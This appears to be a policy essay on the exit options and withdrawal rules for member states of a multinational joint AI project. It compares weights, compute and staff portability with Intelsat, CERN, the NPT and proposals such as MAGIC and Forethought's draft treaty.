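In the earlier worked example, a partner spent 15 on a national prototype and raised its share of the project by 20. If the other side resented this enough to hold back more than 5, the prototype would lose money. A government can reduce that risk if it has another plausible reason for the work, such as keeping a design team employed. However, laboratory experiments in which two people divide a known sum differ greatly from negotiations among several governments that disagree about what an unbuilt aircraft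 will be worth.

### How far this applies to a shared aircraft or satellite system

Most joint programmes fall outside the exit datasets, which include only organisations with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. The International Space Station, for example, has a treaty but no such secretariat. Britain's departure from the European Union qualifies, but the loss of Galileo's secure service was only one consequence of leaving.

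The finding that organisations survive withdrawals applies least to joint programmes. If 100 states share a budget equally and one leaves, each of the others has to pay about 1 per cent more. If one of four equal partners leaves a fighter project whose design cost stays the same, the other three each have to pay a third more. They may also have to replace an engine or a radar, whereas an ordinary organisation can keep meeting without the departed member. The result for founding members is more relevant, because most members of a joint programme helped to start it.

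The return rate probably does not apply to joint programmes either. A state can rejoin UNESCO by paying its dues and sending a delegation, but a state that returns to an aircraft programme after five years finds that other companies have taken over its work and the partners have settled the design, as Turkey has discovered with the F-35. The gap between threats and departures, however, should be at least as wide there, because a minister can threaten to leave without spending anything, while leaving a half-built system is expensive.

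Defence economists use a rule of thumb that the total cost of developing a weapon rises with the square root of the number of partners, because the partners duplicate work and have to reconcile their requirements.

| Equal partners | Total development cost (one country alone = 100) | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 141 | 71 |
| 3 | 173 | 58 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 |

By this rule, a member choosing between a new four-nation project and a national one would pay twice as much to go alone. The British forecasts of the 1980s fit the rule well, since the four Eurofighter nations together planned to spend about twice the estimate for a purely British aircraft. Britain would have saved less than half by joining because it was paying for a third of the work rather than a quarter. One set of forecasts cannot confirm the rule. The rule also leaves out production, where a longer joint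 run should make each aircraft cheaper.

Comparing the same fighters does not show whether collaboration causes delay. The Rafale entered service with the French navy in 2001, two years before the four-nation Typhoon entered service, but did not become operational with the navy until 2004.

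## What a member could take out of a joint AI project

A member of a joint AI project could leave with the finished model, because it is a computer file. The model would keep working without the people who made it, whereas a country that left the F-35 programme would still depend on American support. The departing member would still need chips to run the model and up-to-date methods to build a better one. No group of governments has yet built a leading AI model together, so most of the evidence comes from companies.

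| Asset | Can a member copy it? | Do the others lose it? | How fast does it lose value? | Who holds it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, completely | No, but they are no longer the only holders | Within months | Whoever runs the data centre |
| Training methods | Mostly | No | Within months | The researchers and their employer |
| Data | Yes, unless it stays on its owner's servers | Only if the owner withdraws it | Slowly, for most records | Whoever collected it |
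| Staff | No | Yes | Over a few years away from the work | Their employer, until they resign |
| Chips and data centres | No | Yes | Over a few years | The owner and the host state |
| Access to a hosted model | No | No | At once, if the operator ends it | The operator and its government |

The entries for data and staff are judgements, while companies and researchers have published figures that bear on most of the others.

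### Weights and the machines that run them

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, has a trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A compressed version takes up 594 gigabytes, according to *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer.

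One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough memory for the compressed version, but serving many people takes many such servers. Nvidia recommends units of eight H200s, or four of the newer B200s, and tunes them to give each user about 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. The number of people each unit can serve at once depends on the length of their requests. If it is 50, to take an illustrative figure, a government with 100,000 simultaneous users would need 2,000 units, or 16,000 H200s. That is about 1 per cent of the computing power that the research group Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had in May 2026. Many states could afford to run a copied model, even if they could not afford to train its successor.

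A member that left with both the weights and the reinforcement-learning methods could also improve its copy of the model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Yet the three were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers, can therefore add a good deal without repeating pretraining.

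The remaining members might never learn whether a departing member had kept a copy of the model's weights. Even if it agreed to delete them, nobody could prove that no other copy existed. If every member holds a full copy, each can leave with the system, and the whole project is only as secure as its most careless member. The project could instead store the weights in one or two places and let members use the model over a network. That would reduce the risk of theft, but most members would have nothing to take with them, and whoever ran the data centre could shut them out.

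### Methods, data and the people who know them

Training methods include the model's design, the data mixture, and the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning. Companies guard them closely. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that a rival could learn something useful from a written report, without hiring the people who did the work.

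British scientists who had worked on the American bomb remembered its components but had to repeat many of the experiments. AI researchers might do better, since they can test a remembered idea on a small model within days if they have chips. They would probably still have to relearn how to keep a very large training run going when machines fail. A member whose staff had only tested the finished model, or written rules for its use, would bring home little of this knowledge.

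A government can recall its seconded staff but cannot count on them to return, because they may prefer to resign and stay with the project, especially if the best computers are there.

A member that supplies data can keep control of it more easily. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models. Under its licence, the recordings stay with the communities that gave them. A government could contribute health records or recordings of a minority language on similar terms and withdraw them when it left. But it could not easily withdraw what a model had already learned from them, so it would have more leverage over the next model than the current one.

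### Rebuilding with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a member leaves without the weights and has a tenth of the project's compute (the chips, power and data centres used to train and run AI models). The time it would need to rebuild the system it left behind depends on how fast training methods improve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They compared models of different sizes built with the same methods to see how much capability extra compute adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls about sixfold each year.

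After *t* years, the leaver therefore needs 1/6ᵗ of the original compute. It can rebuild the old system when 6ᵗ reaches 10:

t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 2.30 / 1.79 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three families of models that Ho and colleagues used gave reductions ranging from none to fiftyfold. When they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods, they got about ninefold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold. The table shows how many months a leaver would need at each rate.

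| Leaver's share of the project's compute | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| A tenth | 25 | 15 | 13 |
| A hundredth | 50 | 31 | 25 |

Meanwhile, the project keeps advancing, so after 15 months the leaver has only the system that the project had when it left. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that a tenfold difference in compute was worth about eight months of progress at the frontier. The leaver therefore starts about eight months behind, and the gap grows to 15 months if its compute stays the same while the project's keeps growing. To hold the gap at eight months, it would have to expand its compute as fast as the project did, which would be expensive. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of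 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

One pair of models suggests that the 15-month figure may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, released the following January. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's capability index and GPT-5 scored 150. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, matching GPT-5 with an eleventh of the compute should have taken about 16 months, but Moonshot came close in less than six. However, Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. A developer can also save compute by training on a stronger model's answers, which a leaver could do only if it still had access to such a model.

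The calculation also assumes that the leaver keeps up with the project's methods. If it had to discover them alone, it would need much longer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress in methods is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A leaver with equally good researchers but a tenth of the compute for experiments would work at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 per cent, of the project's pace. The 15 months would become more than three and a half years. The leaver's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether the project publishes its methods or former colleagues share them.

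Some methods also work better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that saves a tenth more compute than its rival in a small training run but is four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A member that left with a tenth of the compute would lose only part of such a gain, but one with a thousandth could lose most of it.

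Anthropic has published evidence on how much methods matter. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated this number, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A commenter in the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest models could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models.

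Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better methods can make training cheaper, but researchers need compute to test the ideas behind them. A departing member with good methods might have enough compute for the final training run but not for the thousands of experiments behind the next improvement.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Even a member that left with nothing could download a fairly good model. Several companies publish the weights of their models, and anyone with enough chips can run them. These open-weight models give every member a minimum outside option.

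Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best models that companies sell without publishing the weights. Raschka (2026) measured the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to a government that would not trust a Chinese model. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months based on the length of task the models can complete. The lag is longer for some skills that governments care about, including cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

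Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. On a public coding test that Amazon (2026) reported, Ergo scored 74 per cent and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71. On tasks that Amazon took from its own businesses and keeps out of the training data, Ergo scored 65 and Opus 5.5 scored 85. Ergo still beat GPT-5.5, a closed model from April, so it was probably months rather than years behind on these tasks too.

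The short lag also limits the value of a copy of the project's weights. If the project's model is only as good as the best commercial ones, a departing member that takes a copy will have something better than a free model for perhaps three to six months. The copy is worth more if the project is well ahead of the companies or has trained its model on secret data that published models lack.

Open-weight models help weaker members most. In the worked bargain at the start, outside options of 10 and 30 led to a 40/60 split of 100 under Nash's rule. If an open-weight model is worth 25 to a partner that leaves, the first partner's outside option rises to 25, the second's stays at 30, and the split becomes 47.5/52.5. If instead an outside option counts only when it beats the offer, the partners split the 100 equally with or without the model.

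This fallback depends on companies continuing to publish open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could not erase copies that governments had already downloaded, but those would be out of date within a year. Mozilla also examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A member could run and adapt such a model but could not reproduce it from scratch.

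### What the host state holds

The country that hosts the project's main data centre has the chips, the power supply and probably the first complete copy of the weights. It could exclude the other members and keep the system running, so it would not need to leave.

The United States is the country most likely to be in this position. In early 2026 it had 77.6 per cent of the computing power of 482 large clusters of AI chips, and China had 10.8 per cent, according to Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*. These figures are a rough guide because they cover only clusters whose location and performance are known. Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

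Ownership and location give governments different powers. A host government can seize a data centre, cut off its electricity or stop its chips from leaving the country. The owner's home government can order the company to stop serving a customer. If the project rented an American company's data centre in Europe, the host government and the United States could each stop the work. If the company's data centre were in Texas, the United States would hold both powers.

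A member that left would also struggle to buy replacement chips elsewhere. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced AI chips, and its main manufacturer is in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

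A member that left would need electricity, even if it had chips on order. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concludes that the time it takes to get power matters more to the economics of a data centre than energy prices or tax incentives. A member that already had a site with a grid connection would therefore have a better outside option than one with more money but no permits.

Chips lose value more slowly than weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, which would halve a chip's value in a little over two and a half years. But a large site loses its lead sooner. The record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a host that kept the world's largest site when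 a project broke up would have only a quarter of the record capacity 14 months later, unless it kept building.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe and AI, argues that foreign governments and companies will "think twice" about restricting a continent's access to AI if it owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. This is plausible, though untested against a determined American government. A region with its own chips could at least run open-weight models and would lose less from a cut-off.

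### Losing access to a hosted model

Most members would probably use the project's model over a network, without holding the weights. The operator could end that access within minutes, much faster than a lack of spare parts would ground an F-35. The member would lose the model and possibly any records stored with it, and would have to adapt software built around the model.

Several organisations lost access to American cloud or AI services in 2025:

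- The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Karim Khan, lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had not stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.
- In July Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.
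- In September Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It had found evidence supporting parts of press reports that the unit was using its technology for mass surveillance of Palestinians.
- The same month, Anthropic stopped offering its models to companies with majority owners in China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies are based.

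American sanctions led to the first case and European sanctions to the second, while the last two were company decisions. A member of a joint project would therefore have to consider the operator's own rules as well as the host government's intentions. None of the four involved a government cutting off an ally's ministries from a leading AI model, so they are better evidence of how quickly a provider can cut off access than of how likely an ally is to use that power.

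A ministry that lost a hosted model could recover faster than an air force that lost its fighters. If the ministry already had chips and an open-weight model in reserve, it could move its simpler tasks to that model in days or weeks and accept poorer results on the rest. A ministry without its own chips would have to rent them, quite possibly from one of the same American companies.

### When AI speeds up AI research

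The calculations so far assume steady progress. If the project's model can do much of the research itself, a lead of a few months could grow.

Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI development. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once the growth in compute for experiments is counted. METR also warned that much of its evidence had several plausible interpretations.

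If the project worked at twice its former speed and the leaver did not, the project would make as much progress in the 15 months the leaver needed to rebuild the old system as it used to make in 30. Leaving would then be close to worthless for any member that expected to compete at the frontier. A member that only wanted a dependable model for its hospitals and tax office would lose much less.

A member that expects the host to pull far ahead by 2028 might be tempted to leave early, because its threat to leave will give it less leverage each year and the host will have less reason to keep it in. States whose power is declining withdraw from international organisations more often, perhaps for a similar reason. A member that left early with the model weights would also have a copy of the AI systems that do the project's research.

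But AI researchers need chips to run, and more chips for their experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, a leaver that relied on AI labour and had a tenth of the project's compute would have a tenth of the labour and a tenth of the compute for experiments, so it would progress at a tenth of the pace. Leaving early makes most sense for a member that already has a large share of the chips, or that expects to keep learning the project's methods from publications and former colleagues. For other members, it mainly means giving up access to the project sooner.

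Smaller members can take some encouragement from the record of open-weight models. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed frontier when Meta published it in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. If AI were already helping the leading companies to pull away, these gaps should have widened, and so far they have not. Radar Digital reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining results have improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, but measured capabilities have not accelerated to match.

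These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A project that kept its best model for its own research could be much further ahead than its published results show, and a member without access to that model would have trouble judging whether it could leave without falling too far behind.

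## Exit rules for a joint AI project

Published plans for a joint AI project describe in detail who would join, how they would vote and where the computers would be, but contain much less about how a member would leave. The clearest withdrawal terms come from proposals for treaties that limit AI development, which do not involve states building anything together.

### What the proposals contain

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international body with a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. Its members would ban large training runs everywhere else. The consortium would work in one highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore.

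The plan would require scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty, and non-compete clauses that would keep them out of similar projects after they leave. It also provides for export controls on AI chips against members that break the rules, but it has no terms for a member state that leaves. Such a state might have little research to take with it, because the consortium would vet its results before sharing them even with scientists from member countries. The greater danger is that the ban on training would no longer bind the state, which would end the monopoly.

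The research organisation Forethought prefers to model a joint project on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) leaves enforcement for later work, including whether any commitment could bind a member that had gained a decisive advantage. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for nine founding countries that gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes. The draft has no withdrawal clause.

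It does suggest what a country that left could fall back on. Countries outside the project that refrained from large training runs would be "in good standing" and would get restricted access to the project's models and a small share of its profits. Members would refuse AI-related trade with all other countries. A country that left and promised not to build a rival could presumably gain good standing. But enforcing the agreement would take two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any action against itself while it remained a member.

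If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw only if all the parties consent, if they evidently meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but the test is strict. Without a clause, a member of Forethought's project that wanted to leave would therefore first face a legal argument about whether it could.

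Both proposals with withdrawal terms are for treaties that would limit AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would ban work towards superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a state must give 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that time, the other members may make sure that it "does not retain the capacity to pursue ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and the departing state must cooperate. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence after leaving, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted military action.

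*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends allowing withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances, with a short notice period of four months. Finke considers a case in which a state outside the agreement buys enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the outside state began building could resume its own work by the time the data centre was finished.

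Finke's notice period protects the leaver from an outside rival, while MIRI's protects the other members from the leaver. A joint project would mostly need the second kind of protection.

### What Intelsat, CERN and the nuclear treaty required

Intelsat was a joint programme whose shareholders paid for its satellites in proportion to their use of them. Governments either held the shares themselves or named a telecommunications company to do so. Under the withdrawal article, which JAXA reproduces in full, a member could leave at three months' notice without giving a reason. From the day its notice arrived, it "shall cease to have any rights of representation and any voting rights". It took on no new financial obligations but still had to pay its share of contracts that Intelsat had specifically authorised before then. Members could also treat a government that broke the rules as having withdrawn.

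Intelsat then bought out the leaver. The operating agreement, published by the Government of Malta, sets the price as the leaver's share multiplied by the value of Intelsat's assets. That value was roughly what the assets had cost, minus depreciation and debts. If the satellites had cost $1 billion, and Intelsat had written off $400 million of that and owed $100 million, a member with a 10 per cent share would have been due $50 million. Intelsat paid in instalments, with interest, over about the same period as it repaid the remaining members' capital.

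An Intelsat member could also reduce its stake without leaving. Every March, Intelsat recalculated each member's share according to its use of the system, and members settled the difference in cash. In the 1970s and 1980s, domestic and regional satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat, so members could move their traffic elsewhere and still keep a seat.

At least one government used the exit clause. The Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice on 10 September 1976, and its withdrawal took effect on 10 December, according to United Nations treaty records.

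Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are named after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's members could not leave for the first seven years. Members can now leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which they give notice, according to *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*, a copy of the treaty on the Dutch legal site Lawreader. If the financial year matches the calendar year, the notice period is one to two years.

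CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) also lets members leave one research programme and stay in others, although they must take part in at least one of the basic programmes. The governing council can set a minimum period of participation, but it must cap spending during that period. If a programme ends with money left over, only the states still taking part share it.

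CERN's exit terms can be fairly mild because it does no military work and publishes its results, which former members can still read. An AI project that kept its methods secret could not offer former members that access.

CERN's break with Russia shows how much easier it is to end cooperation with a non-member. Russia had never joined CERN, and its institutes worked at the laboratory under a cooperation agreement, so CERN could end the relationship without expelling a member. After the invasion of Ukraine, the council decided not to renew the agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. A state that joined an AI project on a renewable agreement would be in the same weak position at each renewal.

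The best-known exit clause in arms control is Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets a member leave at three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. (Finke gives the period as six months, but the treaty sets it at three.) North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it just before the period ended, and announced in 2003 that only one day of the notice period remained. Many members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

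The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require a state that leaves to return the reactors, fuel or equipment it obtained as a member. Some governments have argued that it should, because a state could otherwise build up a nuclear industry with foreign help and then leave to make weapons. Others object that this would penalise the use of a right that led them to accept the treaty. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged suppliers to write a right of return into their export contracts, which does not require amending the treaty. An AI project could likewise require the return of chips, but requiring the return of model weights would achieve little because the leaver could keep a copy.

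| Agreement or proposal | Notice | What the leaver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | 3 months | Pay its share of contracts already authorised |
| CERN | About 1 to 2 years | Pay its contributions until it leaves |
| NPT | 3 months | Explain the extraordinary events to the Security Council |
| MIRI's draft | 12 months | Help the others remove its ability to build superintelligence |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Show that extraordinary events justify leaving |

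### Notice and money

A notice period discourages sudden departures and gives the remaining members time to replace the leaver's money, staff and chips. Twelve months would suit an AI project fairly well if the leaver lost access to new work on the day it gave notice, because weights and methods lose much of their value within a year. But a member that knew this would copy what it wanted before giving notice, so the rule would work best against members that had not planned their departure.

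Ending a member's vote as soon as it gives notice to leave, as Intelsat did, discourages bluffing and stops the member from obstructing decisions about its own exit. MIRI's draft would need a similar rule because its governing council, initially the United States and China, decides unanimously. Without such a rule, a departing superpower could veto the measures meant to disarm it.

A departing member risks having the others spend its money while it has no vote. Intelsat prevented this by making the departing member liable only for contracts authorised before its notice arrived. No court could force a state to keep working through a notice period, but the project could hold back part of the state's capital until the period ended.

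Making members forfeit their contributions when they leave discourages them from leaving after a minor quarrel. But it also makes hold-up easier, because a member that has paid in $20 billion and would lose it all by leaving may have to accept a worse share of the computing time or a smaller say in how the model behaves. Repayment protects that member, but if the project had to pay at once, the member could threaten to leave and demand its money just before an expensive training run. Intelsat reduced both risks by repaying departing members in instalments.

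Its formula would need to change for AI because it values assets at cost minus depreciation. That works well enough for chips, but a trained model may cost billions and be out of date in a year. A member that left 18 months after paying for a model might get nothing back, and would then have a strong reason to take a copy of it instead.

Forfeiture is the easiest rule to enforce against a state, since the project already has the money. An extra exit payment is much harder to collect. The project could ask for a deposit at the start, though poorer members would find it harder to pay.

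### Duties that continue after exit

A project could require former members to keep its secrets, accept inspections and stay below a limit on AI training. These duties are aimed at states that leave to build a rival project. They would also give the remaining members power over any state that left, because those members would judge whether it was complying and could threaten to cut off chips or trade during an unrelated dispute. An independent inspectorate would reduce the risk of such misuse, though the former member would still have to let the inspectors in.

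North Korea is a discouraging precedent for enforcing duties on a state after it leaves an agreement. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and years of sanctions have not made it give up its arsenal. Such duties would be easier to enforce against a state that had to import its AI chips, but not against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

Limits on staff movement would protect the methods that researchers carry in their heads. The non-compete clauses proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues might stop a scientist from joining a private company in another member state, because that state's courts would have a reason to enforce them. The clauses would be much less effective if the scientist's own government left the project and recalled its scientists, because its courts would be unlikely to punish them for obeying.

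Such clauses also affect who joins. A researcher who cannot work elsewhere in the field depends heavily on the project, and a government may hesitate to send its best people if it could not employ them afterwards. Paying former staff during the restricted period would help the researchers but not a government that needed their skills.

### Weights that need several keys

Keeping the weights at one site makes them harder to copy, but the host could shut the other partners out. The neutral host that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest would have less reason to do this than a superpower host, but it might be less able to resist pressure from a superpower.

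Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* proposes encrypting the weights and dividing control of them among the founders, so that two thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them. It suggests splitting the encryption key using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which can be illustrated with a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives three founders one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two founders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One founder alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single point rules out no possible key. To require six founders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

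This would stop any one founder from leaving with a usable copy of the encrypted file. But every sharing scheme also creates vetoes. If n members hold shares and t of them must agree, any n − t + 1 members can block access. With nine founders and a threshold of six, four can keep the weights locked. If three founders left with their shares, each of the remaining six would have a veto, and a fourth departure would lock everyone out. The project should therefore issue new shares as soon as a member gives notice, while enough founders are still willing to cooperate.

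The method needs no court, which is a great advantage against a state. However, a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the data centre at that moment may be able to copy them unless the chips prevent it. The method therefore protects a stored model much better than one in daily use.

### Compute spread across members

Forethought would put half the project's computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. This is meant to discourage the United States from seizing the project once it succeeded.

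Under this split, the members would still have very unequal alternatives to staying. If the other eight founders shared their half equally, each would have about 6 per cent of the total. At the sixfold yearly rate used earlier, a founder that left with that share would need about 19 months to rebuild the project's system, compared with about five months for the United States.

Kill switches reduce the American advantage, but they create a serious hold-up problem if any one founder can use them. A member with 2 per cent of the votes could threaten to stop a training run worth billions. Requiring several members to act together would make such a threat harder to carry out, but would make the switches less useful in an emergency.

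Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches and proposes a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. A founder that destroyed its chips would damage its own outside option, so it would probably do so only if it expected to lose them anyway. The switches would also have to work against a host that controlled the building and had months to look for a way around them. Chips on a member's own soil are a more reliable safeguard, since nobody else can easily seize them.

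### How costly leaving should be

The best argument for severe exit terms is that one departure could start a race. If members can leave easily and take what they have learned, each has to worry that another will leave first, and may keep its best researchers and chips at home as a precaution. That would weaken the project even if nobody left. Severe terms reassure all the members, which is why British ministers liked the Eurofighter's exit costs.

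Finke would go further and omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up. He cites the controversial withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval treaty is an odd example because any member could end it with two years' notice, as Japan eventually did.

Easier exit can make governments more willing to join. Suppose a government sees an 80 per cent chance that the project will benefit it by 20, and a 20 per cent chance that the partners will turn the project against the country's interests. If it could leave in that second case at a loss of 10, joining is worth 14 on average (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10). If leaving would mean a loss of 100, joining is worth −4, and the government stays out. Finke accepts much of this argument. He expects governments to change their minds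 about AI faster than about most other subjects, and warns that they are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. A state that secretly breaks the agreement is more dangerous to its partners than one that gives notice and leaves.

Making it harder to leave would also weaken the smaller members' influence. In Forethought's plan, the eight founders other than the United States hold 15 per cent of the votes between them, and the United States can decide most questions alone. The smaller members' objections would carry little weight if everyone knew they could not realistically leave.

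A fixed date for renegotiation can give members some of the influence that they would otherwise get from threatening to leave. In the negotiations over Intelsat, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology. They accepted American control in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the new terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. This worked for the Europeans because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought points out that if the American lead in AI grows instead, Washington may be less willing to make such a promise.

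The stronger case is for rules that let a member leave with its money but not the technology. A member that left without the weights and kept to the limits on training could get its capital back in instalments and still buy access to the model. One that took a copy of the weights or began a rival project would lose both its capital and its access. These rules would address most of a small state's fears about joining, and would still give it a reason to leave peacefully. They would do little to restrain a host with half the chips, which could give up its capital and keep the data centres.
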